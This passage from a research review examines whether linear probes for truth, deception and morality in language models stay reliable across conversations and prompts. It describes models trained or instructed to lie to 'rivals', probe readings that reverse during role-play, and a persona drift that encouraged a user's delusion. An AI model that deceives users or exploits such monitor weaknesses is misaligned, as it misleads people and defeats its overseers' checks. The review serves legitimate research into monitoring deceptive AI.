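Saurez and colleagues also compared activations for a name, such as "France", with those for descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four datasets, the name's activations were more similar to those for descriptions of its own class than to those for descriptions of other classes in 86.0–97.6% of attention heads in LLaMA3-8B. This supports some shared structure across contexts, but it is a much weaker result than showing that a direction stays fixed.

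### Differences in design behind the disagreement

Token position could account for a large part of the disagreement. Luikham's cosines are about 0.5 on response tokens, but at the last prompt token they are 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. Noise could explain these low cosines, since a probe for spontaneous deception at that position had an AUROC of only 0.604 on its own data. But subtracting the spontaneous fabrication direction from that token made 86.2% of fabricated replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions, so the direction must contain something relevant. Poulis and colleagues also use the last prompt token, while Ying and colleagues average over the response.

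The studies also differ greatly in what they changed between training and test. Wen and colleagues changed the phrase around an object, Poulis and colleagues changed whether the model was about to answer, and Natarajan and colleagues often changed the kind of deception. A stable direction in the first study therefore doesn't contradict large shifts in the other two.

The measures also differ in how similar the directions must be. Wen and colleagues asked whether directions for the same concept were more similar to each other than directions for different concepts were, which can be true even when the cosines are low. A high AUROC in a transfer test doesn't require similar directions.

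## Tests within a single conversation

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a truth direction works late in a conversation, when a monitor may have to read activations after many earlier messages on the same subject. They found that the correct answer to a question can move from the factual side of the direction to the non-factual side within a few turns.

### The procedure and the margin

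The main experiments use the chat version of Gemma 3 27B and follow these steps:

1. Write yes/no questions with a language model, have it rewrite them so that the opposite answer becomes true, and filter the results by hand. "Yes" is then the factual answer as often as "No".
2. Append each question to a conversation twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", and save the activation at the answer token.
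3. Fit a logistic probe to 90% of the generic questions, which cover basic science and simple facts about the model, such as whether it is a language model.
4. Freeze the probe and apply it at each point in a conversation, both to the remaining generic questions and to questions about the conversation's topic.

One turn is a user message plus the reply, and turn 0 is an empty prompt. The researchers summarise each set of questions with a margin:

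margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other answer. The table gives an example with invented scores for two questions about qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

| Question | Answer labelled factual | Scores at turn 0 (factual, other) | Difference | Scores after the conversation | Difference |
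|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you experience qualia?" | No | 2, −1 | 3 | −3, 2 | −5 |
| "Do you lack qualia?" | Yes | 3, −2 | 5 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| Margin | | | 8 | | −3 |

If a conversation raises or lowers all scores equally, the margin stays the same. A general preference for "Yes" also cancels out, because it lowers the first difference and raises the second. But the margin can be negative even when some questions haven't reversed, as in the example, where the probe still ranks the second question correctly.

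### Opposite day

In the short script used for the first experiment, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model replies that it is not opposite day and that it won't give opposite answers, which is itself an opposite answer. Two more turns give examples, such as the claim that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

The instruction alone greatly reduced how well a probe trained only at turn 0 separated factual from non-factual answers. After the examples, the probe scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones. An ethics direction, fitted in the same way to yes/no questions about ethics, also reversed. Both reversals appeared again in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

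Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8% under this script, so the directions may have followed the answer the model treated as appropriate. To rule this out for factuality, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe on a training set that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions. The factual answer is appropriate in the empty prompt but inappropriate on opposite day, so a probe must rely on something other than appropriateness to succeed on both.

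The later conversations used the refitted probe and tested only factuality. The only evidence that an ethics direction can reverse therefore comes from explicitly instructing the model to answer in reverse, and we don't know whether ordinary conversation would have the same effect.

### Replayed conversations

Next, the researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, changing the names so that the user addressed the model as Gemma. One was an excerpt from a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, written by a language model, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ends up calling itself a god.

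The refitted probe kept roughly the same margin on generic questions throughout both conversations. On the topic questions the margin became negative, so the factual answers now scored lower than the false ones. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
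| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness percentages match 19, 10 and 8 correct answers out of 22, so that set may have only 22 questions. If so, guessing would give 8 or fewer correct answers about 14% of the time, and the answers alone would be weak evidence that the model's position on consciousness had reversed rather than become unreliable. The chakras result is much clearer because every answer was wrong.

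The original probe failed on generic questions in the opposite-day test, but it still sorted them correctly during these reversals, so the truth direction as a whole had not reversed. Instead, the model's activations for particular answers had moved along that direction. This complicates monitoring, because a developer could check the probe on ordinary facts mid-conversation, find that it works, and still get reversed readings on the topic under discussion.

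The generic questions were stable partly because of how the researchers chose the layer. They used the one where the probe performed best on held-out generic questions, and they included the conversations under test in that comparison. This choice doesn't explain the contrast with the topic questions, because the conditions ranked in the same order at every layer from about layer 24–26 onward, where factuality became reliably readable.

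Refitting the probe also made little difference, as the original probe gave similar reversals in both conversations. In the consciousness conversation, all answers moved towards the non-factual side, but the factual answers moved further.

Methods that don't use labels did no better. Lampinen and colleagues ran Burns and colleagues' consistency search 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in the empty prompt. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance on the topic questions, and often on the generic ones too.

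### Changing who speaks and how

The replayed conversations contained replies the model hadn't written, which might produce activations that wouldn't occur in normal use. So the researchers also had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, changing the original user messages only slightly to fit. The topic questions reversed in much the same way.

In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma played each side in turn, and after a few turns the margin measured from its activations swung back and forth with the side it was playing. A single added exchange could also undo part of a change. At the end of the chakras conversation, the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. This substantially raised the topic margin, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, it also reduced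 the margin on generic questions, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asked for a story and the model wrote one in a single reply. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margin very little. One about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious changed it somewhat more.

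The effects were similar but weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. This may be due to size itself or to the small model's weaker use of context. Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even with an empty prompt, so the researchers had no reliable starting point for a reversal and could not repeat the conversation tests in that model.

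### Steering at different points

An activation at the answer token comes too late to affect that answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a separate direction for a steering test, using activations at the token just before the answer. This direction predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes" or "No".

| Questions | Effect of steering in an empty prompt | Effect after the full conversation |
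|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Towards "Yes" | Towards "Yes" |
| Chakras | Towards "Yes" | Towards "No" |

The same intervention had opposite effects at two points in the chakras conversation. In the consciousness conversation its effect stayed the same, even though the factuality margin reversed there too. A reversed margin therefore doesn't imply that steering will reverse. But the two tests use different directions at different token positions, and one conversation of each kind isn't enough to show how common either outcome is.

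### Role-play or a change of belief

The reversals may mean that the conversation has changed what the model takes to be true, or that the model is playing a character and its activations reflect what that character would hold true. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second interpretation. The margin swings with each side of the argument, and scripts that the model did not write have about as much effect as its own replies. Stories, where the pretence is explicit, have little effect.

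This interpretation also explains why the refit didn't help. On opposite day, the character knows that the sun is larger than the Earth but says the reverse, while in the consciousness conversation, the character believes its own claim to be conscious. A probe that tracks what the current character believes would rank the facts correctly under both training prompts and still reverse later.

The stories are the weakest evidence. They differ from the conversations in subject and form as well as in how explicitly fictional they are, and the model tells each story once instead of defending a position over many turns. The swings during the argument are better evidence against a lasting change of belief, but they would also fit beliefs that depend heavily on the latest context.

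Two later studies found much less change when a prompt assigned the role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They compared false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false statements that the character would have rejected. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) made the model identify as the character in every test. The statements the character would have believed moved slightly toward the true end of a truth direction relative to those it would have rejected, but they stayed close to the rejected statements and well away from true ones.

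Training could have a larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many subjects. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, emergent misalignment raised the scores of false statements about historical evils by 0.28, while fine-tuning on a character's answers raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14.2% for the character models. A model can therefore speak fluently in a role even though its truth scores change little and it usually doesn't defend the role's false claims when challenged.

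This seems to conflict with the chakras result. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly placed the statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues placed the answers in the model's reply. But the results on historical characters barely changed when the statements were moved to the model's turn, so placement probably isn't the main reason for the conflict.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, placed the answers in the model's turn throughout. They tested characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician in three models, including Gemma 3 27B. In the more demanding test, true and false answers both follow the same character prompt, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the prompt. The table gives the AUROC of three probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

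| Probe | True answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, false ones under the character prompt | Both under the character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Trained on plain and negated facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Adds questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The last probe's training data closely resemble those of the opposite-day refit. This probe never scored below 0.900 in any of the three models, including the one where Lampinen and colleagues' refitted probe reversed. It also ranked answers perfectly in a separate test where a character privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. Playing a character who rejects the facts therefore does not reverse every probe of this kind.

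The gap may arise because the replies already in the conversation matter more than the assigned role. Von Klinski and colleagues used only single-turn conversations and name gradual drift over longer ones as an open problem. Similarly, the opposite-day instruction alone only weakened the separation, which reversed after two examples. Other differences, such as the subject of the questions and the token position, could also explain the gap. Separating these explanations would require giving a model the same role once in a system prompt and once through a replayed history, then applying the same probe to the same questions.

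The original study covers only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions, and most of its evidence comes from one model. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing. The activations come from the answer token, so they can't show whether the reversed representation led the model to its answer. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and don't claim to have found the mechanism.

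### Reversals in self-description

"Do you experience qualia?" is a question about the model, so the answer is a self-report. The consciousness result is therefore direct evidence that the internal coding of a self-description depends on the conversation. The same answer, word for word, can score as factual at turn 0 and non-factual later. The labels assume that "No" is the right answer, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption because only the change in ranking matters.

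Self-descriptions didn't all change together. Gemma answered 90.0% of the identity questions correctly before the consciousness conversation and 86.7% after it. It could apparently still deny being human or confirm being a language model while its answers about experience shifted. After the chakras conversation, in which it had called itself a god, its accuracy on the identity questions fell to 63.3%.

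A model's statements about its own consciousness can also change without a long conversation. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that a formatting instruction reversed a third of one model's verdicts on the subject, though the instruction didn't hint at which answer to choose. This is evidence about the model's words, not its activations, but it suggests that self-reports on this topic are an unreliable basis for defining a direction.

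Long conversations may affect some self-report probes less. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares models' numerical ratings of their own states with probe readings. The paper acknowledges that probes trained on single replies could be less accurate in long conversations, but its validation tests supported using them there.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

If the reversals come from a change of character, we might expect that change to affect the activations more broadly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model is from its usual character, the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's responses to the same 240 questions. The axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for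 the roles that the model fully adopted.

Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Those discussions include the subject on which Gemma's self-descriptions reversed.

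Averaging over turns makes the drift look steadier than it is. The content of the latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant end, while demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The quick swings in the two-sided argument fit this pattern. Neither study measured both the factuality margin and the model's position on the axis, so we don't know whether the margin reverses when a model leaves the assistant end.

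The position on the axis has some connection with behaviour. When the model's first reply lay further from the assistant end, it was more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn (the correlations had a size of 0.39–0.52). Lu and colleagues also tested an intervention that acts only when the score falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis. If the score h · v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the activation doesn't change. Applied at several layers in Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous role, without lowering performance on the capability tests. In one replayed conversation, unmodified Qwen called a user whose relatives were worried "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the intervention, it answered the same messages more cautiously and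 did not encourage the delusion.

The axis comes from answers to single questions, and Lu and colleagues apply it unchanged at every turn. Their account of drift therefore assumes that a low score means the same thing late in a conversation as at the start. The replays give this assumption some support, since raising the score late in a conversation still had the intended effect. But the replays are only case studies, and the steering results on chakras are a reason to check other topics separately.

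Extracting a new direction at each turn tests the assumption more directly. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) does this for a direction that separates agreement from disagreement in a discussion. The directions from different turns became more similar as the discussion went on, so those from early turns were the least representative of the rest. But a turn needed only five examples of each class to be included, so sampling error could explain some of the differences. The paper's main analysis used a single direction fitted to all turns.

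### Methods that assume fixed features

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find concepts without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then label each vector, or feature, by looking at the texts where its weight is high. If a feature's meaning changes during a conversation, a label based on short texts may be wrong in later turns.

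Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the standard training objective also contains an assumption about time. It adds up a separate penalty for the weights *z* at each token, which is mathematically equivalent to assuming that

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

In the two models measured, the number of dimensions needed to describe activations grew steadily with position in the text, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. These results don't fit the assumption that the concepts active at one token carry no information about those active at the next, and that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution throughout the text.

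As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new at the current token. They assume that only the new part is independent over time. On 1,000 chat excerpts, the predictable part clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed smoothly within a conversation, while the output of standard sparse autoencoders changed abruptly. The method worked less well in a late layer of Llama. Most of the evidence concerns how the activations are arranged rather than what they cause.

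Lampinen and colleagues cite this work to support their warning about fixed meanings, but the two criticisms differ. The new method still uses one dictionary for every token, so each vector keeps the same label throughout the conversation. It can represent concepts gradually becoming more or less active. If a feature's meaning reversed, as the factuality reading did on chakras, researchers would still need a separate check at that point in the conversation.

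## Experiments that separate what a direction could be tracking

A probe learns what to track only from its labels. If two properties agree on every training example, the labels can't determine which one the probe will track elsewhere. In a new context where the properties disagree, the probe may fail or rank examples backwards, even if the model represents both properties exactly as before.

The two-dimensional example used earlier to compare AUROC with cosine has this structure. The first coordinate is whether a statement is true, and the second is whether the prompt calls for asserting it, each coded as +1 or −1. Under ordinary prompts the coordinates are equal, and any direction (a, b) with a + b > 0 ranks every true statement above every false one. If the prompt calls for false answers, the second coordinate changes sign and a statement's score becomes (a − b) times its truth value,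 so the ranking reverses if *b* is larger than *a*. The polarity component in truth probes causes reversals in the same way, and the opposite-day reversal may have a similar source.

### The ally and rival game

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that separates the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, using a prompt that assigns a letter to each value. The letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting one particular letter.

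| If "L" means 0 and "K" means 1 | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

Some of the models learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded true answers to allies and false ones to rivals. Others only had a system prompt with instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained logistic probes at the last prompt token, just before the model produces its letter.

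Suppose a researcher trains a "truth" probe only on ally trials. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on all of these trials, so training a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same data and produce the same weights.

Now apply that probe to rival trials. Let s₁ be the score of a random trial whose true bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose true bit is 0. The AUROC for truth is

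P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the two classes swap places. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The two expressions together cover every possible outcome, so they add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels and would hold for any model.

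If a deceptive model had hidden or lost the truth, the AUROC would be around 0.5. The identity matters because an AUROC near 0 could be mistaken for a sign of this.

### Training on both roles

The fix is to train on ally and rival trials together, using the true bit as the label. The true bit and the prescribed answer then differ on about half of the training examples. The table shows the AUROC for truth on new rival trials at the final layer.

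| Model | Source of deception | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, mean of three runs | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, different training settings | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
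| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The true bit equals the prescribed answer when the user is an ally and its opposite when the user is a rival. No weighted sum of answer and role follows that rule, so the probe trained on both roles must have used something else in the activations that reveals the bit.

The last two models give every rival the same value, which is false on about half the trials, so they appear to deceive rivals about half the time. On these trials, a probe that followed only the model's own answer would score 0.5, and one that followed the prescribed answer would score below 0.5. The measured scores are well above 0.5, so the ally-trained probe mostly tracks the true bit in these models. The same training labels can produce a truth probe in one model and something close to an answer probe in another.

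The outcome also depends on the layer. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe worked in earlier layers, fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 through the last layer, 42. The cosine between the two probes also fell, from about 0.98 at layers 4 and 8 to 0.53 at the last layer. Two directions with a cosine above 0.5 can therefore rank the same trials in opposite orders. In the two-dimensional example, this happens once a direction is more than 45 degrees from the truth axis, and a cosine of 0.53 corresponds to 58 degrees. But the last-layer cosines were similar (0.53–0.59) in all four reward-trained models that Jayabahu compared, including ones without a reversal, so the cosine doesn't predict when a reversal will occur.

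Jayabahu also compares two kinds of deception in a simpler version of the game. The ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on a Llama model that had learned to deceive through rewards and 0.985–0.998 on one that followed an instruction to deceive. The instructed model was also less reliable, lying on only 73.5% of rival trials, so this gap doesn't establish that training hides the truth more thoroughly than an instruction does. The difference disappeared in eight comparisons from other model families where both versions played the game perfectly, with the probe scoring 0.000 on both.

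### How far the result reaches

The probe trained on both roles had about 700 examples, while the ally-trained probe had about 350. Jayabahu didn't test probes with equal amounts of data, so some of the improvement may come from the extra examples rather than from separating the labels. The method also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

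A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit. The successful probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt that the model carries forward, which would not show what the model believes. Jayabahu therefore wrote prompts that require the model to work out the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts use "more" instead of "fewer", so the answer depends on both the quantities and the rule.

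In the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both roles could read a stated bit by layer 4. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the same kind of probe was at chance on the inferred bit until after layer 16 and reached 1.000 at layer 24, although the quantities and the rule were each perfectly readable at layers 8 and 16. The delay suggests that the model computes the bit between layers 16 and 24, and that the probe isn't just detecting a word in the prompt. But the instructed model deceived only 54.5% of rivals and answered only 73.3% of allies correctly. Three attempts to train a model by reward to deceive about an inferred bit all failed, so the most striking result is still limited to stated bits.

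A control version of this task shows how a known shortcut produces a reversal. If every training prompt uses the "more" rule, the bit depends only on which quantity is larger. A probe trained on these prompts scored 1.000 at layer 8. When the researcher changed the rule to "fewer", the same probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 and 0.939 at layer 28. The earlier directions tracked the comparison of quantities, while the later one was much closer to the bit itself. Someone unaware of the shortcut might have concluded that the representation of the bit is unstable under rewording.

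The direction that measured truth better also had less influence on the model's answers. Jayabahu added each direction to layer 32 of the instructed Gemma, in the version of the task with a stated bit, and measured how often the model truthfully told rivals that the bit was 1. Across the tested strengths, this rate ranged from 16.1% to 92.9% with the ally-trained direction, but only from 36.5% to 52.4% with the direction trained on both roles. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that good probes are often poor steering directions. Neither effect shows that the model uses the direction to represent the truth, because adding the same vector on every trial could bias the model towards answering "1".

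### Refitted and frozen probes

Whether a probe is refitted or frozen can also make a direction look more or less stable. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, ranging from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value was wise to a demand to lie every time. Jayabahu used one version as the reference and, for each of the other 14, compared a probe refitted on that version's ally trials with a frozen probe from the reference version. The second row of the table comes from a different test, which transferred directions from the game with a stated bit to the one with an inferred bit.

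| Change of context | Training trials | AUROC of refitted probes | AUROC of frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 other wordings of the instruction | Allies | 0.080–1.000 | 0.875–1.000 |
| From a stated to an inferred bit | Both roles | 1.000 by layer 24 | As low as 0.282 |

The frozen probe worked on every version, but a researcher with only the refitted scores from the first row would conclude that the wording can reverse how the model represents truth. For the version with the largest gap, both probes classified all the ally trials correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The ally data therefore could not have shown which probe would fail on the rival trials.

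The strength of the instruction doesn't explain the spread in AUROC either. From the mildest of five versions to the strongest, the refitted AUROC was 1.000, 0.790, 0.998, 1.000 and 0.080. Two versions under which the model deceived almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5% of rivals) gave 0.998 and 0.080. More likely, small changes in the activations altered the refitted weights' balance between truth and prescribed answer, which ally trials don't constrain.

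The activations changed with the wording, and from layer 16 onwards they changed more on rival trials than on ally trials under all 14 versions. The frozen result therefore shows that one direction continued to rank the trials well despite these changes, not that the representation stayed fixed. The result may also depend on a lucky choice of reference, since the study didn't test others. If Jayabahu had frozen the probe that scored 0.080, it might have ranked trials backwards under many of the versions.

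In the second row, the frozen probe did worse. A refitted probe still decoded the inferred bit from the model's activations, but along a different direction from the one for a stated bit. The two scores come from partly different sets of trials, and this model deceived only 23.5% of rivals, but the gap is large.

When the labels are ambiguous, a refitted probe may score low only because it learned the other property. Reporting both scores is useful, but separating the labels first matters more.

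An experiment that separates two properties can still leave others correlated. This may be why Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed in later conversations even after they trained it on opposite-day examples.

### Deceptive instructions and actual lies

The deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and of Natarajan and colleagues learn to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one. Whether this also makes them detect lies depends on how often the two labels agree. Jayabahu derives the rate for rival trials, where half the prompts carry each instruction. Let d_H be the share of replies that are lies under the honest instruction and d_D the share under the deceptive one. The labels agree when the model doesn't lie under the first or does lie under the second, so

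agreement = ½ [(1 − d_H) + d_D]

If the model always obeys, the agreement between instruction and behavior is 1, and no test on that data can distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. Gemma and Qwen always obeyed in the basic version of the game. Llama lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, an agreement of 0.785, so the trials where it disobeyed could separate the two detectors.

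Jayabahu ran that test on Gemma with five wordings of the instructions, training each probe on four wordings and testing it on trials where the fifth told the model to deceive. Only two of the five wordings produced enough obedient and disobedient replies for the test. At the final layer, the AUROC for ranking lies above truthful replies was 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other, so neither probe detected lies reliably. The two probes were trained on different sets of wordings, so the gap between their scores is not a case of one direction changing its meaning.

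Probes of this type may still be useful in practice, since they have succeeded on some tests of strategic deception. Jayabahu doesn't claim that ambiguous labels caused the failures other researchers have reported, and results from one game with single-letter answers couldn't show that they did.

### From a "moral direction" to three possible readings

Moral directions have the same problem, because wrong acts are usually also more unpleasant than right ones, people describe them in harsher words, and they often harm someone. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported the first moral direction in a transformer, the earlier language model BERT. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues turned actions such as stealing, lying, loving and helping into questions like "Should I lie?", using several templates. They averaged each action's vector over the templates and took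 the main axis of variation among the actions as the moral direction.

This axis captured 25.64% of the variance, and its scores correlated with people's moral ratings. It also gave reasonable scores to many phrases with added context. But the researchers averaged over templates before computing the direction, which removed the differences between prompts, so the result can't show whether each template would have given the same direction. They also didn't extract the direction from pairs that were equally pleasant but differed morally. A second language model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, had no single dominant axis; its first two captured 12.11% and 7.86% of the variance.

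In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested what "moral" components respond to in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could depend on any of these.

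The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one phrase in each pair better by a particular standard. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 whose ratings agreed well enough with the intended category.

| Standard | Better version | Worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking the child | 80 |
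| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting the tent | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | Avoiding the host | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Hacking the hedges | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting the statistic | 24 |
| None (description) | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after severe drought | 40 |

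The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs for the four other norms 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each phrase appeared in two frames, one ending in "is morally" and one in "is". The model's verdict was the total probability of 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones. Its preference on a pair was the difference between the verdicts on the two versions.

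### Heads and features in the moral study

Liga and colleagues first tested ten attention heads in each model, which they had chosen because they changed the moral answer on a separate set of moral prompts. For each new pair, they ran the worse version with one head's output copied from the better version, and measured how much the verdict changed. To compare different kinds of pair, they divided each head's effect by the total over all heads.

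If the ten heads were specific to moral content, they would account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about etiquette or prudence. The ratio of the first share to the second was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92–1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84–0.96). Without the word, the heads still accounted for four to five times the share of ten random heads. They therefore seem to contribute to judgments by any of the five standards.

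Removing the heads gave the same result. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the ten heads with their averages, the models lost the following shares of their preference for the better version (medians over the 14 models):

| Frame | Moral pairs | Pairs for the other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| "is" | 18% | 21% |

On 400 short scenarios from an existing ethics dataset, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for random heads. The result therefore isn't limited to phrases the researchers wrote.

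Even "normative" may be too narrow a label. The heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on the pairs for other norms than on the descriptive pairs, but all the descriptive pairs were about things rather than people. The researchers added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on the pairs for other norms, although the new pairs didn't involve judging anyone's conduct.

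The features from sparse autoencoders, by contrast, mostly detected the word "morally". They had been selected because they responded more to moral prompts than to neutral ones. In all 14 feature dictionaries, they responded to descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" at 70–99% of their level on moral phrases. On moral phrases without the word, their response fell to 1–33% of that level.

An earlier test in Llama-3.2-1B shows how this error arises. The original moral prompts ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically", so the final words always matched the content. The table shows the average response of 91 features after the researchers swapped the final words.

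| Content | Own final word | Exchanged final word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |

These features' responses also depended on where the moral word appeared and on which token the researchers read. When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence, the features responded hardly more than they did without any moral word, so moving the same word to the start of the prompt would have made a stable "moral" feature seem to disappear. The dictionaries captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so these results are better evidence about the dictionaries than about the models.

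### A direction for verdicts and a direction for morality

Liga and colleagues also computed differences of means between the acceptable and unacceptable versions. The direction from moral pairs had cosines of 0.72–0.94 with the direction from pairs for the other norms. Adding the direction for the other norms to the activations made verdicts more favourable for moral, other normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models. Subtracting wrong acts from right ones therefore gives largely a general direction for good and bad, at least in these short phrases.

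The models represent which standard applies. When they completed "is a matter of" after a phrase, they gave the most probability to the annotators' standard in 81–92% of cases. Another set of pairs differs only in who might suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral member in 90% of these, which is good evidence that it doesn't rely on topic alone.

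This information had little effect on the verdicts. In the eight smaller models, the researchers estimated a direction associated with moral words and removed it or replaced it with another standard's direction. In seven of them, this lowered the preference on moral pairs by 2–11% and affected the other pairs less or not at all. A direction computed as moral phrases minus phrases about other norms made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but it lowered verdicts on every kind of phrase, not just moral ones.

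What a researcher calls "the moral direction" thus depends heavily on the comparison:

| Contrast | What the direction may mostly track |
|---|---|
| Right acts and wrong acts | Whether something is good or bad |
| Moral prompts and neutral prompts in another frame | The word "morally" |
| Moral matters and matters of etiquette, prudence and so on | Whether a moral standard applies |

The evidence comes from phrases and one-sentence scenarios, and the chat models received plain text without their usual formatting. When the task was instead to choose between two options labelled A and B, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing every random set in only six or seven of the 14 models. The shared machinery for verdicts may therefore matter less for choices than for opinions.

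### Other tests of moral directions

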